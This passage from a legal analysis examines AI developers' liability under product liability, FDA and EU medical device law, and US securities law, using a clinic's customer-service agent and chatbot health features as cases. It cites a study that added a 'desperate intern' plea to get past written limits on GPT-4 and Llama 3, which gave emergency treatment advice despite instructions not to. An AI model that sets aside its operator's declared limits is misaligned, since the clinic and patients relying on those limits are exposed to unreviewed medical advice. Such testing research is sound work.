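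The patient has no warranty in states that chose Alternative A, and in other states has no broader warranty than the clinic had. Section 402B is more promising for the patient than it was for the victims in *Benavides*, who were bystanders, because the patient was using the agent. The clinic's reliance on the advertisement could also substitute for the patient's own. But a court would again have to treat software as goods, and the advertisement would have to contain a false statement of fact.

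In a failure-to-warn claim, the developer would cite the words "not for medical advice". By Bloom's reasoning, those words are an instruction rather than a warning, because they do not mention that a wrong answer could injure someone. The developer could reply that everybody knows a wrong dose is dangerous. The patient would answer, as the victims in *Benavides* did, that the hidden danger was in trusting this agent with the question. If the developer's logs contained thousands of questions about pills, the patient could add that the developer should have warned the clinic after the sale. Sharkey notes that manufacturers can have a duty to warn after a sale when they learn of a substantial risk.

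Design defect is probably the patient's best claim in the United States, if the court accepts the agent as a product. The developer could have made the agent refuse questions about doses or pass them to a nurse, much as Tesla could have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Claims about missing safeguards of this kind survived in *Garcia*, and the usage policy shows that the developer had considered the risk. Sharkey also argues that a company whose model goes into someone else's product can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The developer's best reply is that the clinic violated written terms by changing the agent's job, and a jury might well accept much of that argument. If the injury cost $40,000 and the jury divided fault as it did in *Benavides*, the developer would owe $13,200 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

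In the EU, for an agent marketed after 9 December 2026, the patient would not need to have read anything about the agent or to prove that the developer was careless. Once the patient's claim was plausible, the patient could ask the court to order the developer to disclose the logs. The disclaimer "Not for medical advice" would still count as part of how the developer presented the agent. Its weight would depend on whether it was reasonably foreseeable that a clinic would use a customer-service agent for questions about medication, and the logs might contain evidence on that question.

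## How medical device law builds duties on the maker's declared intended use

In medical device law, the purpose a maker declares for its product determines whether a regulator reviews the product, how much evidence the maker has to produce, and what the maker may advertise. The maker's claims therefore matter much earlier than in product liability law, where courts examine them after an injury.

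In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a few words can change how it treats a product. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document from January, gives the example of software that tracks a user's sleep, work and exercise. If the maker claims that this "may help living well with anxiety", the FDA does not intend to regulate the software. If the maker claims to treat an anxiety disorder, the wellness policy no longer applies and the software is probably a medical device. Several duties then follow from the declared use:

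1. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body.
2. The intended use and its risks place the device in class I (low risk), class II (moderate) or class III (high).
3. The class largely determines the evidence. Most class I devices need no review. Most class II devices need *clearance*, for which the maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, with the same intended use. Class III devices generally need *premarket approval*, a full review of safety and effectiveness that usually includes clinical trials.
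4. The maker may promote the device only for the uses the FDA has authorised. Unless the device is for prescription use, the maker must also supply what the eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines as directions that let a layperson use it safely for its intended purposes.
5. After the sale, the maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and must return to the FDA before making a major change to the intended use.

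A company that declares only a minor use when it asks for permission to sell a device gets an easier review, but it may not then advertise the device for a major use.

### Objective intent

In US law, a device's intended use refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling (21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses*). Labels, advertisements and other statements can show this intent, as can the device's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. For a new device, the FDA usually relies on the maker's application and draft labelling, according to FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017). Once the device is on the market, the agency can consider the wider evidence.

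When the FDA last amended the rule, one commenter argued that only promotional claims should count. The agency's reply, in the Federal Register (2021), cites decades of cases in which sellers disclaimed the use they intended. One vendor sold "incense" marked "not for drug use" as a substitute for cocaine, and an appeals court held that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". Other sellers offered unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, and the judge thought the lack of labels might even strengthen the case against them. Claims alone can also establish intended use. A court treated ordinary honey as a drug because the seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases.

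Many of these sellers were plainly pretending, so the cases are an imperfect guide to an AI company that sincerely does not want people to use its model for diagnosis. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the FDA may look beyond marketing claims. In a tobacco case in 2000, four dissenting justices pointed out that the statute says "intended", not "claimed", but the majority left the question open. Lower courts have mostly agreed with the FDA that it may look beyond those claims.

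The 2021 amendment added a product's "design or composition" to the regulation's list of evidence of intended use. The FDA described this as longstanding policy in an explanation quoted in Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021). Whatever its terms of service said, a developer would struggle to argue that medical use was unintended if it had trained a model on patient records, paid doctors to grade its answers and built a tool for importing test results.

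### Off-label use

Doctors may lawfully use an authorised device for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed (*off-label use*), because the FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine. The maker may not promote such a use but will often know about it. The regulation used to require a maker that knew of another use to supply labelling for it, which seemed to make mere knowledge evidence of intent. Since 2021 the FDA may not conclude that a firm intends an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using the device that way.

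This protection would not help most AI developers. It covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised for some use or exempted from review, and only their use by health care providers. A general-purpose chatbot has no authorisation, and many of the people who ask it about their health are patients. Even without the protection, a developer's knowledge that people use its chatbot this way may not be enough on its own to prove intent.

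Intended use in this sense is much narrower than foreseeable use in tort law. A manufacturer that knows surgeons use its catheter off-label can foresee that use, but its knowledge doesn't prove that it intends the use. A court that borrowed the device definition for a negligence case would excuse developers who had watched a dangerous use spread and done nothing.

### Intended purpose in Europe

European law relies more on the maker's own words. Article 2(12) of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745) defines *intended purpose* as the use for which a device is intended "according to the data supplied by the manufacturer". Those data include the label, the instructions, promotional and sales material, and the maker's clinical evaluation. Unlike the American test, the definition does not mention design or the circumstances of sale. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition.

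The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under earlier law in *Brain Products v. BioSemi* (2012). BioSemi sold a system for recording brain activity and said it was not for medical use. A competitor tried to stop the sales because BioSemi had not certified the system as a medical device. The court held that a product that measures a bodily process needs no such certification if its maker did not intend it for a medical purpose.

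A European maker cannot disclaim a use in the instructions and advertise it elsewhere, because both documents help define the device's intended use. Software with a medical purpose is in class IIa or higher if it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is in class III if those decisions could cause death.

Britain's regulator, the MHRA, applied the same reasoning to chatbots soon after they became popular. According to its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a model is unlikely to be a medical device if it is directed only at general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims. If the developer makes a medical claim or the model is adapted for medical use, it is likely to be one. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to what a chatbot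 does, and argues that regulators should treat models that offer something like therapy as medical devices.

### Devices that change after release

A maker normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a pacemaker better than a machine learning model, which its developer may want to retrain every few months. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker obtain permission in advance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without another application.

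The maker of a hypothetical program that finds signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner, and promise to release an update only if it still detects 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The maker could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new intended use. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them or the FDA issued guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

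A plan of this kind is an unusually useful capability claim because it combines a forecast about future versions of a product with a test that each version must pass. The maker breaks the law if it releases a significant change that fails the test.

### Chatbots and the limits their developers declare

Device law assumes that a maker can keep its product within the declared use. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether written instructions could keep a language model within a declared use. The work later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025).

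The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama 3 that they were support tools in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. The models were allowed to offer information to a health professional but not to replace or direct their judgment, for example by naming a specific treatment in an emergency. The researchers then asked for advice in five specialities, first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as sepsis or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each set of requests five times, giving 25 answers per model for each kind of request.

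None of the final answers about preventive care broke the rule. In the emergencies, a plain request for help led to violations in all of GPT-4's answers and 52 per cent of Llama 3's. The intern's plea, which the researchers had meant as a way round the restriction, produced lower rates of 80 per cent for GPT-4 and 36 per cent for Llama 3.

These figures come from the preprint and describe two models from May 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Breaking the rule was not always bad. For an overdose, GPT-4 advised calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. The preprint describes all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, but it also lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for an overdose, which is hard to defend. The experiment does show that a developer or clinic cannot assume a model will respect a limit just because it is written down.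 Weissman and colleagues add that the FDA authorises devices for specific uses, whereas a language model will answer "off label" questions about almost anything. They suggest that the agency could authorise general decision support, or assess firms instead of products, but they concede that nobody knows how best to test something with such a broad purpose.

American policy on such products changed somewhat in January 2026, when the FDA revised two guidance documents. One covers wellness products, and the other, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which tools for health professionals fall outside the definition of a device. Software for patients does not qualify for this exclusion, and software for professionals must meet four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The first, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes it, is that the software is not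 meant to process medical images or signals. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must also be meant to display or analyse medical information, to support a professional's decisions, and to let that professional check the basis of each recommendation.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the revisions as deregulation. He said of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. He made an exception for companies that claim to be "medical grade", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. The documents are more cautious. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither document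 specifically mentions AI, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the decision support guidance is no fundamental shift. The wellness guidance also goes beyond claims, since a product loses its wellness status if its user interface or functions include treatment guidance.

| What the maker offers | Probable status in the United States |
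|---|---|
| Software that records sleep and exercise, for people living with anxiety | Wellness product that the FDA does not intend to regulate |
| Software that suggests treatments to a doctor and shows its reasons | Not a device, if it meets the four conditions |
| Software that tells patients what dose to take | Device |
| A general chatbot that answers health questions and carries a disclaimer | Unsettled |

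The FDA has begun to consider the last two rows. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper would rank risks by how independently a product acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a conversation can begin as general information and gradually become an instruction. A single declared use may not cover the whole conversation. The FDA also lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks of generative AI, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

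The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also thinks the paper neglects the more basic problem of how a maker should specify an acceptable answer when the same question can produce many different ones.

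*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers want developers to be responsible for how these devices perform, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part ranking of risk but asks the agency not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. The paper does not settle that boundary, the one that matters most to companies that make general chatbots.

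Those companies now sell health features directly to the public. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare four days later, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Both let users connect their medical records. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to adults across the United States in July. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

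OpenAI's launch material described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, written by two students, disputes the effect of those words. It argues that OpenAI knows people ask ChatGPT about their health, that many will use the new service in place of a doctor, and that the product is designed without safeguards against this. On its reading of objective intent, the service is a device and the FDA should be obliged to act.

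Missing safeguards are weak evidence of intent, since a search engine doesn't stop people from looking up their symptoms either. The steps OpenAI took are stronger evidence. *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI built a way to import medical records and had hundreds of doctors write realistic health scenarios and criteria for scoring the answers. OpenAI can reply that helping people understand a test result is different from diagnosing them, and the discussion paper shows that the FDA has not decided where to draw that line. The students' claim that the FDA must act is harder to support, because American courts rarely order an agency to enforce the law. Private citizens cannot enforce the device statute themselves.

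An injured user can still sue under state law. On 22 July, the day before OpenAI's national launch, Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued the company in San Francisco. According to CBINEWS's account of the complaint, ChatGPT told him that his dizziness and swings in blood pressure were not warning signs and advised him to stay in his recliner. Winters says he delayed treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a pulmonary embolism. His claims include strict liability, negligence and practising medicine without a licence, and he wants the court to halt the health service until an independent audit finds it safe. OpenAI denies the allegations and says that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care.

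### When approval protects the maker

Device law also protects makers from some state tort claims if their devices go through the most demanding review. Since 1976, a federal statute has barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. A jury verdict under state tort law can count as such a requirement, and two Supreme Court cases against the same manufacturer show when it does.

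Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed. Medtronic had got the device cleared by showing it was equivalent to older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her claims to proceed because the FDA had reviewed the device for equivalence, not safety. The justices noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a clearance and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

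*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had gone through premarket approval. Medtronic had warned doctors on the label not to use the catheter in calcified arteries or inflate it beyond eight atmospheres. Charles Riegel's doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres in a heavily calcified artery, and it burst. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that federal law blocked Riegel's claims about the catheter's design and labelling, because the FDA had approved both and Medtronic could not change them in ways that affected safety without the agency's permission.

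Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury sees the patient injured by a device but not the patients it has helped, whereas the FDA weighs both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients and had given no sign that it meant to take away their right to sue. Scalia's argument depends on the quality of the FDA's review, and would have little force if the agency had only filed the manufacturer's paperwork.

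Even premarket approval does not protect a maker that breaks the terms of its approval. A patient can bring a state claim that "parallels" federal law, for example by showing that the maker departed from the approved design. Some courts also allow claims for breach of express warranty, reasoning that the maker's promise, rather than the state, created the duty. Others hold that approval bars these claims. Allowing them fits claim-based liability better, since a company that promises more than its approved label has chosen the higher standard.

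### What carries over to AI models

Courts could easily borrow the objective intent test. In a negligence case, they can already consider design, advertising and sales practices alongside a disclaimer, and the FDA's cases show how. Those cases support the last sentence of the proposed rule, which covers exclusions that a developer's own conduct contradicts.

Change control plans would also suit AI developers, who often replace or retrain their models. A developer could state in advance which abilities it expects an update to change and which error rates the update will not exceed. A court could then compare the update with the plan, even if no regulator had approved the plan.

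The rest of the system works less well without a regulator. An FDA reviewer checks whether the maker's evidence supports the declared use, and can refuse permission if it doesn't. Nobody does this for most AI models, so a developer can test its product on one kind of question and sell it to customers who will ask another. A general-purpose developer also loses very little by excluding a use. A device maker that does so can't advertise the device for that use, and hospitals may hesitate to buy it, but a chatbot company can write "not for medical advice" and still collect subscriptions from people who use the chatbot for that.

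The FDA's discussion paper would preserve this division of responsibility for models that companies build into devices. The agency would review the finished device but not the developer of the underlying model. That developer could file confidential information with the FDA, perhaps including its system card, for device makers to rely on in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use and that the device maker would remain responsible. Filing would at least put the developer's claims before an official who could question them. But it would be voluntary, so a developer with something awkward to disclose could decline.

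In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) proposes combining regulation with tort law, using medical products as the model. When a technology is new, regulators don't yet know which rules to write, and lawsuits can reveal the information they need. Her example is fracking, which energy companies adopted before anyone understood its risks to groundwater. In her view, much of the control over risk during this transition should come from liability, while the FDA shifts its focus from approval before sale to monitoring afterwards.

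That argument also counts against giving AI developers the protection Medtronic received in *Riegel*. If society learns about new risks through lawsuits, blocking those lawsuits early would be a mistake. Publishing its own system card also subjects a developer to less scrutiny than the pacemaker in *Lohr* received, and that pacemaker's 20 hours of review did not give its maker immunity.

### The clinic's agent as a medical device

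The clinic's customer-service agent is not a medical device in the United States or the EU if judged only by its developer's words. But the FDA's wellness guidance gives medication dosing as an example of a medical purpose, and the exclusion for decision-support software doesn't cover software for patients. An agent that a company intended to answer patients' questions about their medication would therefore be a device.

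Whether the developer intended that use depends on the evidence. The developer could point to its "not for medical advice" disclaimer, but logs full of questions about pills would count against it. The developer could not use the 2021 protection for firms that merely know of other uses, because the FDA has never authorised the agent for any use. Even so, the logs might not be enough on their own to show intent. The case against the developer would be much stronger if its engineers had helped connect the agent to the clinic's prescription records. In the EU, an advertisement or sales pitch that offered the agent for medication questions would matter more than the engineers' help.

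If the developer instead declared the medical use and asked the FDA to authorise a clinic edition, the 2 per cent error rate would be almost worthless, because the FDA would expect tests on medication questions. It might also want a "shadow" trial, one of the methods in the discussion paper, in which the agent drafts answers during normal clinic hours but no patient receives them. A change control plan could let the developer replace the underlying model as long as the rate of wrong doses stayed below a stated limit.

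If a patient then took a wrong dose, the case would depend largely on how the agent had reached the market. If it had been cleared, the patient could probably sue over its design, and the developer's application would be good evidence of the errors the developer had foreseen. If it had received premarket approval, *Riegel* would block most of that claim. The patient's best hope would be to show that the developer had switched to a new model without running the tests in its plan.

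## How securities law treats forecasts and opinions that prove wrong

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, does not certify that a company's statements to investors are true, and a notice on the cover of every prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public, says so. Securities law relies instead on penalties and lawsuits after the statements are made. Many of those lawsuits concern forecasts, because investors care mostly about a company's future earnings. Congress and the courts have therefore had to decide when a wrong forecast was only a mistake and when the company is liable for it.

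An AI developer raises the same problem when it writes, "We do not expect this model to give meaningful help with cyberattacks." *Baxter v. Ford* required the seller to know that its claim was true before making it. Under that rule, the developer's sentence would be close to a guarantee, and few developers would risk publishing it. Under securities law, liability depends mostly on whether the company believed its forecast and what it had done to check it.

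### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

The general ban on securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. An investor who sues under it must prove five main things:

1. The company made a *false or misleading statement* of fact. A half-truth counts, such as reporting that a model failed a hacking test but not that it passed on the second attempt. Complete silence does not count, as the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024).
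2. The fact was *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important.
3. The company acted with *intent or recklessness*. Carelessness is not enough. The complaint must also set out facts that make fraud at least as convincing an explanation as any innocent one, usually before the investor has seen a single internal document.
4. The investor *relied* on the statement.
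5. The statement caused a *loss*. If a false claim added $5 to a $50 share, and the price falls to $40 because the truth comes out during a market slump, the investor can recover about $5 and not $10.

The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and magnitude. These are the P and L of Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but here they determine what a company has to disclose rather than which precautions it has to take. Under this test, a small chance of a catastrophic cyberattack could be material.

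*Basic* also made reliance much easier to prove. In an efficient market, the share price reflects the company's public statements, so a court may presume that anyone who bought at that price relied on the statement at issue, even if they never read it. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

The SEC can sue too, and it does not have to prove reliance or loss. It can also use a separate statute, part of which requires proof only of negligence.

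### Stricter liability for registration statements

A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for false claims in that statement, and the Supreme Court has called that liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
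| Statements covered | Any public statement likely to influence investors | The registration statement |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the shares | People who bought shares issued under that registration statement |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters escape if they investigated reasonably |
| Reliance | Required, but often presumed | Usually not required |
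| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The company must disprove it |
| Silence | Not enough alone | Enough, if the law required the company to disclose the fact |

Damages under Section 11 start from the price the investor paid, up to the offering price, and subtract the share's value at the time of the lawsuit or, if the investor had already sold it, the sale price. The section resembles an express warranty because a seller who was honest and careful may still have to pay.

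The burden of proof on investors therefore depends on where a developer makes a claim. Investors have to prove something close to dishonesty if a listed developer publishes the sentence about cyberattacks in a system card, but not if it publishes the same sentence in a registration statement.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

Since 2024, regulators and investors have brought a series of cases over what companies said about their AI:

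| Company | What it said | The true position, according to the SEC, prosecutors or investors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to predict successful companies | It had not built that ability | Paid $225,000 in March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | Paid $175,000 in March 2024 |
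| Presto Automation, a maker of drive-through ordering systems | Its AI removed the need for people to take orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | SEC order in January 2025, with no fine |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers did, and the rate of automation was effectively zero | Founder charged with fraud in April 2025 |
| GigaCloud, an online wholesaler | It used AI in its logistics | It did not | Judge let a Section 11 claim proceed in January 2025 |

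Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The Presto order rested partly on a statute that requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone had lied.

Most of these claims were about the present. Nate's investors could discover, without understanding machine learning, that people in a call centre were typing in the orders. Claims about how well a model works are harder to disprove, but courts have let investors sue over some of them. In 2023 a federal court in Ohio allowed a suit against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, over its claim that the model had a significant advantage over conventional credit scores. The court dismissed vaguer praise as puffery.

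In June 2025, Apple shareholders sued over a statement that was closer to a capability forecast. A year earlier, Apple had announced a more capable version of its assistant Siri, which it later delayed. The shareholders allege that Apple did not have a working prototype when it made the announcement. A delay does not prove fraud, so the suit depends largely on that allegation.

Private securities class actions rose 30 per cent in the first half of 2026, and those about AI dominated, according to Randall's *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that total SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, but the law firm warns clients not to read the lower number as lower risk. The SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency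 was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

Some of that effort goes into pursuing ordinary fraud that merely mentions AI. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* describes as targets both people who use AI to deceive social media users and companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. In September 2026 the SEC described fake AI trading schemes that cost small investors more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). Such cases offer little guidance on how the law treats an established developer that misjudges its own model.

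### When an opinion misleads

The main case on honest opinions that prove wrong is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers. Investors argued that Section 11 made Omnicare liable because the statement was wrong, even if the company had believed it.

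The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that readers understand from "we believe" that the company might be mistaken, so an opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because events prove it wrong. She wrote that an opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. Several appeals courts have since applied the same analysis to fraud claims under Rule 10b-5.

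Suppose a developer's registration statement says, "We do not expect this model to give meaningful help with cyberattacks," and a criminal group then uses the model to break into a chain of hospitals.

**The developer did not believe it.** Perhaps the executives who approved the sentence had read and agreed with a memo from their own security team predicting such attacks. The investors would win on this point, but they would need the memo or a witness to prove it. A developer that was merely too optimistic would not be liable on this ground.

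**The sentence contains a false fact.** As written, the sentence contains hardly any facts. If the developer had added "because it solved none of the 40 tasks in our hacking test", and the model had solved three, the sentence would be partly false even if the developer sincerely expected no harm. The word "meaningful" also lets the developer argue that any help the model gave was slight. A definition, such as "more than a competent programmer could get from a search engine", would give a court something to measure.

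**The sentence leaves out its basis.** A reasonable investor would assume that the developer had seriously tested the model it was about to sell. The sentence could mislead if the developer had tested only an early version, or had put little effort into *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. It could also mislead if the developer had not disclosed that an outside tester reported the opposite.

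The third route has limits. Kagan explained that people expect an opinion to rest on conflicting evidence, so a company need not disclose every fact that points the other way, such as a junior lawyer's disagreement with the colleagues handling the matter. A junior engineer's doubts about a model would probably matter just as little, but a written objection from the head of security might matter a lot. Investors also have to identify the particular facts the company left out, which Kagan called "no small task".

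Justice Antonin Scalia objected to this part of the ruling. He thought that people who hear "I believe" assume only that the speaker thought it had sufficient grounds, and that an objective standard would invite attacks on honest opinions. His view would protect a developer that sincerely thought an afternoon of testing was enough. The majority's approach is better for AI because a court can examine how the developer tested its model without deciding whether anyone could have known if the developer's opinion was correct.

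A disagreement over one of Anthropic's reports shows how small the difference between a fair and a misleading opinion can be. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in a private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. A reader of the public sentence might have expected a wider margin. Anthropic could answer that its best estimate was below two, and that it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. The report was not a registration statement and nobody has sued over it, but an *Omnicare* dispute about a capability forecast would probably depend on details like these.

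### The safe harbour for forecasts

By the 1990s, companies complained that investors sued whenever a forecast failed and the share price fell. Congress responded in 1995 with a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under § 78u–5 of the U.S. Code, a company is not liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if either of these is true:

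- the company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make the forecast wrong; *or*
- the investor cannot prove that the statement was made or approved by an executive officer who actually knew it was false or misleading.

Because the protections are joined by "or", the first one, read literally, covers a company whose executives knew their forecast was false, if they gave good enough warnings with it. A 1995 congressional report, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, supports this reading. It says courts should not examine the speaker's state of mind when they apply the first protection.

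The second protection helps even a company that gave no useful warning. Recklessness is not enough to defeat it, and neither is an engineer's knowledge if no executive officer shared it. That would give a developer a reason to keep bad test results from senior managers. Rane describes an incentive not to foresee harm, and this rule would write that incentive into the law.

The statute restricts private suits but not suits by the SEC, and it covers only companies that already file regular reports with the agency. It does not cover financial statements or takeover bids made directly to shareholders. It also imposes no duty to update a forecast, whereas a manufacturer that learns of a substantial risk after a sale may have to warn its customers.

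It is doubtful that the sentence about cyberattacks would qualify as a forward-looking statement. The statute defines one as a projection of financial results, a plan or objective of management, a statement of future economic performance, or an assumption behind any of these. A claim about what a model can do is not one of the first three, though a developer could argue that it was an assumption behind a sales forecast. But courts also refuse to protect statements about the present. In a 2001 survey, the law firm Paul, Weiss found fourteen cases over fifteen months in which courts had done so. A finished model already has most of its abilities on the day of release, even if nobody has discovered them, so an investor could argue that the sentence describes the model as it is.

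The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. The matching provision in the Securities Act has the same exclusion. Investors in an IPO have no public share price or record of past forecasts to help them judge the company's optimism.

In a submission to the SEC, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that the exclusion suppresses nearly all public projections in IPOs and leaves reasonable investors worse off. A company can still rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed before the statute and which can protect a forecast accompanied by specific warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that both private and public companies can use this defence, though its exact standard varies between courts.

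### The trouble with boilerplate

Companies tend to print many warnings when warnings can protect them. In their annual reports, they warn that competition may increase, key staff may leave and computers may fail. Risk sections have stayed long even though the SEC's rules discourage including risks that could apply to any company, and require a summary of no more than two pages when the section exceeds fifteen.

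Courts have tried to enforce the requirement that warnings be "meaningful". In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), investors sued Baxter, a medical products company, after it missed its growth forecast. Baxter had published a list of specific risks. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that a company need not name the risk that later sinks its forecast, but must disclose the main risks as it sees them at the time. The court could not tell from the complaint whether Baxter had done so, so it let the case continue.

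That ruling is a sensible reading of "meaningful", but it undermines the purpose of the safe harbour. To learn which risks a company considered important, a court has to look at what its managers knew, and Congress wanted judges to dismiss weak cases before that inquiry began. The inquiry exposes honest companies to the expense the statute was meant to spare them, but a court that relies only on the published documents can reject only the emptiest warnings.

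Warnings can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let investors sue Facebook for warning that someone *could* misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the company's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

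Chatbots already carry a boilerplate warning, a line under the text box saying that the model can make mistakes. That is true of every model and every kind of question. If courts gave developers a safe harbour for such warnings, the line would protect a developer that knew its model often got drug doses wrong.

### Anthropic's forecast to investors

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages and include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also says that criminals could use the company's models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", and that the company may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains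 that the filing still plays down the danger, and describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate.

One passage is much more specific. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It applies if the company observes *or expects* its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The company revised what it told investors about this threshold twice in about two weeks:

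| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and it might fail to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not of what it had observed from current ones |

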